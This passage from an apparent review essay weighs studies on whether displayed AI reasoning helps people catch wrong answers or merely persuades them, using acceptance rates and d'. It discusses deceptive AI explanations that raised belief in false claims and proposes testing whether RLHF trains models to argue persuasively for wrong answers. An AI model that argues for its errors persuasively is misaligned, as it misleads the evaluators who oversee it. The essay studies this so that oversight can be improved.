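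A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72. In both cases the explanation misled people further, but its added effect was less than half that of the verdict. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected.

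Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. This finding is weaker than it sounds, because they did not preregister the comparison and because an honest explanation that a headline is false can't much change the belief of someone who already doubts it. Length and reading level are unlikely to explain the difference, since neither differed significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

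One finding cuts against the idea that any reason will do. The researchers classed an explanation as logically invalid if the verdict wouldn't follow from it even if it were true. With false headlines, invalid deceptive explanations left belief 0.35 points lower than valid ones did, about as much as an explanation had added in the first place. At least some readers were checking whether the reason supported the verdict. (For true headlines, the difference was not significant.)

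### The reply

Defenders of displayed reasoning can accept most of this evidence and still think persuasion is useful. When an AI is usually right, making people readier to agree with it usually makes them more accurate, as display A did in the earlier example. People also reject a lot of good advice. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) acknowledges that supporting explanations cause overreliance, and proposes showing them when a user's trust is low. It hypothesizes that this would reduce the rejection of right answers more than it would increase the acceptance of wrong ones.

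This defense works if mistakes do little harm and the AI is reliable on the questions at hand, but it is a weak defense of showing reasoning in particular. If the only benefit is that people agree with the AI more often, developers could get the same benefit by telling users how often the AI is right. In the Bansal experiment, a confidence score did about as well as an explanation.

A better reply is that the same text can persuade and inform. Discrimination, d', captures the informing part. A companion measure captures how ready people are to accept answers in general:

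readiness = ½[z(H) + z(F)]

Suppose showing the reasoning raises the share of right answers people accept (H) from 60% to 85%, and the share of wrong answers they accept (F) from 50% to 60%. Their readiness to accept answers rises from 0.13 to 0.64, so the reasoning persuades. But their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') also rises, from 0.25 to 0.78, so it informs too. If half the AI's answers are right, people's accuracy rises from 55% to 62.5%, even though they accept 10 more of every 100 wrong answers. A rise in F is therefore not enough to show that reasoning only persuades.

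Some studies do suggest that people react to the content of explanations. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) found that false explanations lowered trust when people ranked a model's responses. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) found that explanations did not significantly raise trust in an AI's plans once the researchers held the plans' correctness constant. People may have cared more about whether the plans worked than about the explanations.

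### Evidence that would separate persuading from informing

Three comparisons would help, as long as researchers report H and F separately:

| Comparison | If reasoning only persuades | If it also informs |
|---|---|---|
| Real reasoning against empty text of the same length | Same H and F | Higher d' with real reasoning |
| The same wrong answer with a visible flaw or a hidden one | Same F | Lower F when the flaw is visible |
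| The same reasoning, padded with extra words | H and F both rise | Little change |

In 2019, Eiband and colleagues recommended comparing real explanations with ones that carry no information, because a study that compares explanations only with no explanation can't separate the effect of their content from the effect of their presence. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, included an empty-text control and attributed a rise in confidence to the presence of text rather than its content. But their judges were language models standing in for people, so the result is a reason to run the experiment on humans and can't replace it.

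The training argument needs a different test. Researchers could compare a model before and after RLHF, giving both the model and the reward model full information. They would show some evaluators only the model's answers and others the answers with arguments. If training teaches the model to argue persuasively, adding the arguments should raise F more after training than before. If F rises equally with and without the arguments, training has only made the model's wrong answers more plausible.

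## The view that the outcome depends on the cost of checking

A third view is that the outcome depends on how much work it takes to check the answer. Evaluators who can check it quickly will usually do so and catch many of the errors, but those who would have to redo the whole problem will tend to accept the answer or ignore the AI. This might explain why these experiments had different results.

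Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Their standard for success is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. They argue that explanations of how a model reached its answer usually fail this test because a person can know how a model decided without knowing whether it is right. They think even reasoning that misrepresents how the model worked is useful for a single decision if the reader can confirm the answer with it.

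They illustrate this with an AI that classifies only 10% of images correctly, but whose explanations always let people tell whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone would accept the AI's correct answers, classify the remaining images unaided, and reach 82% accuracy.

Fok and Weld also list 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three the AI's answer and a confidence score were enough to produce it without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld made these judgments after the results were known.

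### A maze, a quotation and a diagnosis

Fok and Weld's clearest example is a path through a maze. Finding a way out can mean exploring many dead ends, but following a highlighted path to the exit is quick. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, that route fails, but another might work. A path to one exit also can't show that that exit is the nearest of three. Fok and Weld conjecture that people would need to see the shortest path to each exit to check this.

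A quoted passage can work in the same way. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography, the reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. But if an AI calls a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader has to read to the end of the review to find that the reviewer calls the film terrible.

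In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) tested whether quotations help people judge an AI's answers to factual questions. The AI was wrong half the time. People who heard the answer and a confidence score accepted 40% of the wrong answers. Adding a spoken sentence from Wikipedia lowered this to 34%, and people also accepted more of the right answers. People who saw written passages accepted 30–32% of the wrong answers, but no group saw a written confidence score without a passage for comparison.

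Most of the remaining errors came from plausible passages that didn't answer the question. Asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the AI named Saint Anthony of Padua and quoted a sentence about his birth name and religious order. A reader can notice within seconds that the sentence doesn't mention adoption, but many people accepted the answer.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had extracted from science articles, and planted errors in 30% of the facts. Each person saw the full article, three relevant paragraphs quoted from it, or an AI's explanation. The rates below for accepting right answers (H) and wrong answers (F) are estimates calculated from the average acceptance and accuracy rates.

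| Display | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 71.5% | 91% | 26% |
| Quoted paragraphs | 33.0 | 64.7% | 84% | 19% |
| AI-written reasons | 25.4 | 86.5% | 98% | 60% |

Discrimination (d'), the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, is between 1.8 and 2.0 for all three displays. People judged about as well with the quoted paragraphs as with the full article, and took less time. The AI's reasons were the quickest to read, but they mostly made people more likely to accept its answers. People who saw the reasons couldn't open the article, so they had little to check them against. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) draws the same contrast between sources, which make verification easier, and explanations, which may only make an answer feel complete.

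A confident diagnosis with reasons is harder to classify as easy or hard to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases, with or without help from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped physicians find and correct the AI's errors.

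Their other results make this doubtful. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80% against 75%). A regression that adjusted for the difference in accuracy still favored step-by-step reasoning, but the reasoning had no significant effect in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. Fok and Weld's argument would explain these results, because a radiologist can check a claim about a scan only by reading the scan, which is most of the work of making a diagnosis.

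Even an obviously bad reason may do little to help people judge an answer. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which explanations showed that a biased AI was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density, but clinicians' accuracy still suffered. A bad reason doesn't prove that the diagnosis is wrong, so a clinician who notices it still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

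### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefits. They ran five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies.

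The mazes measured 10×10, 25×25 or 50×50 squares. Some people saw only the AI's suggestion. Others also saw its route, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw a highlighted route | Highlighting reduced overreliance only in the 50×50 maze |
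| 2 | 340 (170 new) | Highlighted or written route | Less overreliance with highlighting in the 25×25 and 50×50 mazes |
| 3 | 286 (31 new) | How obvious the AI's mistake was | No overreliance when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of $0.01 or $0.50 per correct answer | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Maze size and type of route | People gave up more pay for explanations that saved more effort |

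In the smallest maze, people could find the exit easily, so a highlighted route saved them little work. The researchers expected highlighting to help in the 25×25 maze too, but it made no clear difference there. In the largest maze, highlighting also made people more accurate overall, so they weren't simply rejecting more of the AI's answers, right or wrong.

The written directions contained the same route as the highlighting, but people who saw them overrelied about as much as people who saw no route. This is good evidence that the effort of using an explanation matters as well as its content. It also counts against a simple version of the persuasion view, in which any explanation makes people more trusting.

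Study 3's finding of no overreliance is less certain, because only 15 people saw the blue routes and the study was exploratory. In Study 5, people chose between the AI's suggestion alone for 100 credits and the suggestion with a route for fewer credits. The offer changed with their choices until it settled on a price. They gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route in the 25×25 maze than in the 10×10 one, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for written directions.

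Mazes are close to an ideal case for this view. The AI's route was sound exactly when its answer was right, so anyone who found a wall crossing knew to reject the answer. Prose reasoning, however, can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, or look sound and reach the wrong one. Vasconcelos and colleagues say they don't know how far their results extend to high-stakes decisions or questions without a clear answer.

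### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe their framework in words, but a simple version fits in one line. With p again the share of right answers, let q be the chance that a check catches a wrong one, G the gain from catching it, and c the checking cost. Someone who would otherwise accept the answer should check it if:

(1 − p)qG > c

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, a check catches 75% of its errors, and catching an error is worth $2. The expected gain from checking an answer is 0.2 × 0.75 × $2, or $0.30. If a check takes two minutes and the evaluator values their time at $0.20 a minute, checking costs $0.40, so they should accept the answer unchecked. If a better display halves the time, checking costs $0.20, so they should check. F, the share of wrong answers they accept, then falls from 100% to 25%.

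Now suppose the AI improves to 90% accuracy. The expected gain from checking drops to $0.15, so checking is no longer worth its $0.20 cost. An evaluator who checked 1,000 of the old AI's answers would accept 50 of the 200 wrong ones. If they stop checking, they will accept all 100 wrong answers in 1,000 from the new AI, twice as many errors as before.

The evaluator is still better off, because the time saved is worth $200 and the extra errors cost only $100. But if the errors harm someone else, such as a patient, a choice that is sensible for the evaluator may be bad overall. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) reaches a related result in a more general model, in which AI advice changes how much information people gather and can make their decisions worse.

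Checks can also reject right answers. If a check rejects a share r of them, and each such rejection costs M, the expected gain from checking falls by prM. With p at 80%, r at 5% and M at $1, the reduction is 4 cents, so the one-minute check would still be worthwhile.

Evaluators can also solve the problem themselves. If that takes less effort than following the explanation, as it may in a small maze, the explanation won't change much. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) uses a similar model to show that effort can even lead people to defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are. If a right answer is worth $2 more than a wrong one, someone who is 90% accurate gains only 20 cents on average by using their own answer instead of an 80%-accurate AI's. They are better off accepting the AI's answer if avoiding the effort of solving the problem is worth 30 cents to them.

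### Misjudged costs and imagined checks

People act on their estimates of these quantities, and those estimates may be wrong. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people overestimate what language models know. In the example above, someone who thought the 80%-accurate AI was 90% accurate would stop checking and accept all 200 wrong answers.

People also misjudge their own skill. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) cites a study in which people gained little from AI help because they overestimated their own accuracy. Such overconfidence could lead someone to reject good advice, or to skim an argument and assume they would have noticed any mistake, which amounts to overestimating q.

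Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people supervise AI agents, described something close to the cost-benefit model. They checked less when the stakes seemed low, when they were short of time, or when the AI had succeeded repeatedly. Some did this deliberately, but some lapses went unnoticed at the time and are hard to call strategic.

A more serious problem is that people may mistake reading for checking, as they can with any fluent text. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw the AI's reasons accepted about three times as many wrong answers as people who saw quoted paragraphs, yet both groups rated their confidence at 4.2 out of 5. A display that is easier to read but no easier to check could therefore raise F.

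People won't necessarily check an answer just because checking is easy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that links to sources can reduce overreliance, but that few people inspect the linked evidence.

The view is also easy to defend after the fact. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations failed in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues because the review task was too easy and the explanations of the LSAT questions were too complicated. That may be true, but one could say something similar about almost any negative result. A fair test has to measure the effort of checking separately, for instance by timing people who have to check every answer. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring whether justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones. This would be useful, but it would measure the outcome,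 not the effort that is supposed to explain it.

### What to expect from trees, experts and time limits

If the outcome depends on how much effort checking takes, subquestion trees should lower F more than prose does when the whole question is hard and people can check each subanswer quickly. They should make little difference when the question is easy, or when checking a subanswer means rereading everything, as with the sales tax on the jacket. A tidy tree that is no easier to check might even make people more trusting. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which experts on knowledge graphs (diagrams of linked facts) trusted wrong AI outputs too much when the outputs came with helpful-looking visualizations.

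Fok and Weld point out that people must know a task well enough to recognize a correct solution, so novices may gain little from reasoning they can't judge. Experts can check steps faster and more reliably, but they may also be able to answer the question without help. The largest benefit should go to people who can judge the steps but would struggle to produce the answer, though even they have to decide to check. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

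Time limits should matter most when checks are slow. An evaluator with one minute can look at a quoted sentence but can't reread a long article, so a shorter limit should raise F more when the check requires rereading the article. Extra time should help people much more if they have something to check the answer against than if they can only reread the AI's argument. Designers can also encourage checking by making it harder to accept an answer without thinking about it.

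## Do people shown the reasoning reject more wrong answers?

People shown the reasoning mostly don't reject more wrong answers. In three experiments that compared AI answers with and without reasoning, showing the reasoning raised acceptance of right answers (H) by 4 to 15 percentage points. The change in acceptance of wrong answers (F) ranged from a 3-point fall to a 9-point rise. It is harder to say whether people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, partly because the experiment closest to the question is small.

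### Exam problems that people could not solve

Palod and colleagues recruited high school graduates to judge answers to engineering exam problems. The participants knew enough science to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment.

Five groups of 25 people each saw a different display. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw the model's full reasoning trace, the third a summary of the trace, and the fourth a one-sided explanation that a different model wrote afterward to defend the answer. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, which argued for and against the answer. The d' (discrimination) values are calculated from the two acceptance rates.

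| Display | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative". They conclude the same about one-sided explanations, and say that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But the trace raised the share of right answers people accepted to 75%, while the share of wrong answers they accepted stayed at 54%. If the trace had only made people readier to accept answers, they should have accepted about 70% of the wrong ones. People were 60.4% accurate with either the trace or the two-sided explanation.

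Two other claims in the paper go further than its results. It says traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. But false trust was highest with the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% with the trace and 43.9% with the one-sided explanation. A footnote acknowledges this and attributes it to the participants' limited knowledge. The paper also says only the two-sided explanation led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, but the summary also did both, to a lesser extent.

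These results don't prove that traces help, because each percentage in the table comes from only about 100 judgments. Even if we treat those judgments as independent, the advantage in d' over the bare answer is about 0.42 for the trace and 0.38 for the two-sided explanation, each with a standard error of 0.26. The two-sided explanation's 7-point reduction in F has a standard error of 7 points. The ranking of displays also changed with how familiar people said they were with a problem, and those groups were even smaller. The study gives some reason to think that both displays help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't give good reason to think that only one does.

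When people said the trace helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they said it didn't help, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. From these figures, we can work out that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with about 45% of those with helpful traces. An unhelpful trace may therefore be a weak sign that the answer is wrong. One-sided explanations seem to remove this sign. People called 83% of them helpful, and when they didn't, their judgments were no better than chance. However, people rated helpfulness after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

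The choice between a trace and a two-sided explanation also depends on how often the AI is right. If these acceptance rates held for an AI that is right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 answers, people shown the trace would accept about 66 more right answers and about 7 more wrong ones than people shown the two-sided explanation. The two-sided explanation would be better only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

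### Explanations with and without sources

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger, preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw an answer from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Half the answers came with an explanation, and half came with links to three sources.

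The researchers generated these explanations by asking ChatGPT why a particular answer was correct, even when it was wrong. So the explanations are closer to the one-sided ones in the exam study than to the traces.

| Display | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

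A negative d' means that people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. This comes from the choice of questions. The researchers wanted questions that people couldn't answer from memory, so they kept the 12 out of 32 that most people in a pilot study got wrong. On such questions, the wrong answer often sounds more plausible than the right one.

Explanations alone raised acceptance of correct answers (H) by 11 points and of wrong answers (F) by about 5. The resulting change in d', which measures how well people tell the two apart, is only about as large as its standard error, so it is weak evidence that the explanations helped people judge the answers. Among answers that already had sources, adding an explanation raised H by 6.5 points and F by 8.7, and d' fell slightly. Here the explanations seem to have persuaded people to accept more answers without helping them judge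 which were correct. Sources alone raised H by 6 points and lowered F by 10.

Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When people opened a source, they accepted 63% of wrong answers, compared with 76% when they didn't, and they took about twice as long. Since people chose whether to click, some of this gap may be due to who clicked rather than what they read. The links were all real and mostly accurate, and Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant ones could make a wrong answer look more trustworthy.

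Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question after a wrong answer. When the answer came with neither an explanation nor sources, 65% wanted to ask one, but with an explanation, only 28% did. In everyday use, a follow-up question might expose the mistake, so an experiment that records only people's final answers may understate the harm of explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes an experiment designed to capture this effect, in which people can either use the AI's prediction or do more research.

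An earlier study by Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, compared showing people explanations with showing them source text. Eighty people each judged 20 claims that other people had written to be hard to verify, with 16 people assigned to each display. GPT-3.5, now a very old model, gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

| Display | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
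|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Wikipedia passages, no AI verdict | 79% | 46% | 2.5 |
| AI verdict with explanation | 87% | 65% | 1.0 |
| Passages, AI verdict and explanation | 87% | 57% | 2.7 |

Overall, people were about as accurate with the explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and much faster. But with the explanation, they went along with most of the AI's mistakes, and giving them the passages as well only partly corrected this. An explanation that argued both sides misled fewer people, but it also made people less accurate on claims the AI had judged correctly. The study had no group that saw the AI's verdict without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of the harm came from the explanation and how much from the verdict itself.

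### Agreement that proves nothing

The clearest case of persuasion comes from an experiment on used cars. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw the photographs, the specifications and an overall verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. Some people also saw two separate verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. Some saw written explanations.

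| Display | H | F | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 67.8% | 56.2% | 0.31 |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.6% | 0.24 |
| With an explanation | 71.9% | 60.0% | 0.33 |
| With separate verdicts and explanations | 77.4% | 64.6% | 0.38 |

The fullest display raised people's accuracy from 61.8% to 66.9%, but barely changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d'). As with display A in the earlier example, they gained accuracy mainly by following a usually correct AI more often. Always following it would have made them 75% accurate.

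The researchers had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two separate verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore didn't indicate whether the overall verdict was right, but people treated it as confirmation. When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them raised H from 70.8% to 80.0% and F from 62.5% to 75.0%. When they disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing, even though disagreement might seem like a reason to look more closely.

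This should worry people who want to break AI answers into parts, because several parts that point the same way can look like independent evidence even if one model wrote all of them. But the test put decomposition at a disadvantage, because the separate verdicts were opinions about the price that a buyer couldn't quickly check. A wrong subanswer such as "10% of $60 is $8" is much easier to refute.

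### When the flaw is in plain sight

Reasoning can help people reject wrong answers only if they notice when the reasoning is bad. They often do, but noticing affects their decisions less than one might hope.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. With only three such questions, something else about them may have contributed to the difference. People accepted about 73% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, so an obvious contradiction seems to have canceled the persuasive effect of an explanation but done little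 more.

Similarly, Si and colleagues found that when people correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the reason they gave most often (41%) was that it contradicted itself. In one case GPT-3.5 called a claim about the death and burial of Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave details that confirmed it.

A flaw in the reasoning can also lead people to reject a right answer. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people answers to six easy factual questions and planted errors in half of the reasoning. In their published example, the AI correctly says that Miami is not on the West Coast, but the flawed reasoning starts by placing Miami in California. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of answers with flawed reasoning. If the other answers were also right, the flaws made people accept fewer right answers, and the study doesn't show how often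 people accept wrong ones. It also had no group that saw answers without reasoning.

*Critical or Compliant?* tested flawed reasoning with both right and wrong conclusions. Each of 800 people read one chain of thought about a moral scenario with a picture, reported whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated their agreement with the AI's verdict from 1 to 7. A verdict counted as right if it matched the label in a published set of scenarios.

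| Reasoning | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Agreement, right verdict | Agreement, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% | 5.86 | 2.54 |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% | 5.15 | 2.81 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 4.62 | 2.45 |
| Invented fact | 51% | 78% | 4.68 | 2.07 |

People caught most of the contradictions and invented facts, so they were not just skimming. But they were more likely to report an error in the reasoning when the verdict was wrong, whether or not the researchers had planted an error there. The gap in error reports between contradictory and clean reasoning was about the same, at 51 points with right verdicts and 55 with wrong ones. People seem to have judged the reasoning partly by whether they agreed with its conclusion.

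Some of the 27% may not have been false alarms, however, although the researchers hadn't planted an error. Reasoning that reaches the wrong moral verdict has probably gone wrong somewhere, even if it contains no contradiction, invention or gap. It may, for example, give too much weight to one consideration.

The planted flaws mostly lowered agreement with the AI's right verdicts. A contradiction lowered agreement by 1.2 points when the verdict was right but by only 0.1 when it was wrong, because people already disagreed with the wrong verdicts. Even when the reasoning had no planted flaws, average agreement with wrong verdicts was only 2.54. The results were very different for the trivia questions and exam problems, where people often had no firm answer of their own. Reasoning may persuade people much less when they already have a view. But everyone in this study saw reasoning, so we can't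 tell from it what they would have thought of the verdicts alone.

People who missed an error agreed almost as much as people who read error-free reasoning, with average agreement of 4.08 and 4.21. The average was 3.30 for people who caught the error.

### Steps that people like but don't check better

One response is to lay out the reasoning so that flaws are easier to find. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) tested this with school math problems. Eighty people each judged four answers from Llama 3.3, two of which were wrong because of the model's own mistakes. Some people read an ordinary chain of thought, while others read a version in which each step contained everything needed to check it and linked to the earlier steps it relied on.

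People rated the restructured steps as more useful and easier to use. They judged 62% of answers correctly, compared with 68% for people who read the ordinary chain, but the difference is not statistically significant.

Schröppel doesn't report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, but we can work out rough limits. Only 13 of the 37 people shown restructured, self-contained steps caught at least one of their two wrong answers, compared with 24 of the 43 people shown ordinary chains. Combined with the accuracy figures, this means the share of wrong answers accepted (F) was between 65% and 76% with the restructured steps and between 44% and 64% with the ordinary chains. There is some sign that the restructured steps made people worse at catching errors, and none that they helped, but the groups are small and the difference could be chance.

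Length may be part of the reason. Steps that repeat their context take more words, and in a separate test of the model, the restructured answers were about three times as long. Given the argument about the effort of checking, a format that makes each step clearer could still fail if the whole answer takes longer to check.

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found a mismatch between what people like and what helps them. It compared text with argument diagrams in two kinds of reasoning task. In both, people preferred the format that left their trust less closely matched to whether the AI was right.

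### Confident wording

The tone of the reasoning can matter as well as its content. Sun and colleagues added to some of the reasoning a sentence expressing the AI's certainty or hesitation about its own thinking. People accepted 96% of answers with the confident sentence, 91% with no such sentence, and 84% with the hesitant one. Both kinds of sentence were added to sound and flawed reasoning alike, so they did not indicate which reasoning was reliable. Yet acceptance differed more between the confident and hesitant versions (12 points) than between sound and flawed reasoning (8 points). Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when people clicked a button made no significant difference.

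*Critical or Compliant?* varied how confident the wording was throughout the reasoning, with words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". People reported errors in 40.5% of confident reasoning chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 50.4% of hesitant ones. Their agreement with the verdict hardly changed. The paper concludes that a confident tone makes people scrutinize the reasoning less.

That is plausible, and the paper reports that the effect was strongest for missing steps, which people already found hardest to notice. But the overall percentages seem to include the chains with no planted error, because they average about 46%, whereas people reported errors in about 58% of the flawed chains. Some of the overall drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms, which would be an improvement.

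### Readiness against discrimination

Three of these experiments included a group or condition that saw only the AI's answer, so we can calculate how each display changed people's general readiness to accept answers and their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Readiness is again the average of z(H) and z(F). We calculated the changes below relative to the answer alone, using unrounded figures.

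| Task | Added to the answer | Change in readiness | Change in d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam problems | Full trace | +0.20 | +0.42 |
| Exam problems | Summary | +0.03 | +0.23 |
| Exam problems | One-sided explanation | +0.24 | +0.28 |
| Exam problems | Two-sided explanation | +0.01 | +0.38 |
| Factual questions | Explanation | +0.25 | +0.17 |
| Factual questions | Sources | −0.06 | +0.49 |
| Factual questions | Explanation and sources | +0.17 | +0.44 |
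| Car prices | Separate verdicts | +0.16 | −0.07 |
| Car prices | Explanation | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Car prices | Separate verdicts and explanations | +0.25 | +0.07 |

The standard error for a change in d' is roughly 0.26 for the exam problems, 0.16 for the factual questions and 0.14 for the car prices. The standard errors for a change in readiness are half as large. These approximations ignore that one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

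By this measure, explanations clearly made people more willing to accept answers to the factual questions, and separate verdicts did the same for car prices. One-sided explanations and full traces probably had the same effect on the exam problems, though the evidence is weaker. Only sources clearly improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Explanations shown with sources did about as well as sources alone, so the improvement came from the sources.

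Supporting reasoning therefore tends to make people accept answers more often, as the persuasion view predicts, but it may also help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The three experiments allow seven comparisons between answers with and without one-sided reasoning, if we include explanations added to sources and to separate verdicts. In six, d' was at least slightly higher with the reasoning. None of these differences is convincing by itself, and the comparisons overlap, but a small real benefit is quite possible.

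The results for sources and car prices fit the view that the outcome depends on how hard the answer is to check. A link gives people something to check an answer against, while an explanation of the AI's opinion about a car mostly doesn't. The exam results are harder to explain this way, because checking a long trace for a problem you can't solve is a lot of work, yet the trace produced one of the largest improvements in the table. Either people noticed easy-to-spot signs of trouble, such as confusion in the trace, or the improvement was partly luck. An experiment would need about 80 people per display, instead of 25, to have a good chance of detecting a difference that large.

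## What reading the AI's reasoning does to people's own knowledge and self-assessment

Evaluators often know something that the AI doesn't. For example, a shop assistant might know that the state doesn't tax clothing, so the customer buying the $80 jacket gets $40 in change. The AI's reasoning won't mention this, so the assistant has to remember it and overrule the AI. Evaluators also need a realistic idea of how often they are right to decide when to overrule the AI and when to defer to it. Reading the AI's reasoning could interfere with recalling what they know or with judging their own accuracy.

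### Hiring with a fact the AI lacks

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) ran a preregistered experiment in which 752 people played hiring managers and earned bonuses for correct decisions. In the first phase, they saw scores for each candidate's education and experience. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the same two scores and ten earlier hiring decisions. In the second phase, people also saw a score for personality fit, which helped determine the correct decision. The researchers told them the AI didn't have this score. In both phases, people made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final decision.

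One group saw only the recommendation. A second group also saw brief reasoning, which gave one argument for it, and a third saw extensive reasoning, which gave three.

| Measure | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, first phase | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, second phase | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from first to second phase | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

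People in every group sensibly followed the AI less once they knew something it didn't, but the drop was smaller among those who saw reasoning. Their accuracy also improved less. Both differences from the no-reasoning group were statistically significant, though only narrowly for brief reasoning. Three arguments had about the same effect on agreement as one, which is evidence against the idea that longer reasoning is more persuasive.

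Chen and colleagues conclude that seeing an AI's reasoning crowds out people's private knowledge. That is a strong description of a partial effect, since people shown extensive reasoning still improved their accuracy 82% as much as people shown none. But the effect is notable because everyone had already made their own decision and knew what the AI was missing.

The displayed reasoning was also more one-sided than a typical trace. The researchers had a model rewrite Gemini's reasoning as three reasons supporting its decision, in the style of someone thinking aloud. In one example, the AI rejects a candidate because the company had previously turned down someone with the same experience and much more education. This argument is sensible for the experience and education scores, but it can't account for the third score.

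### How much of the smaller gain comes from a better start

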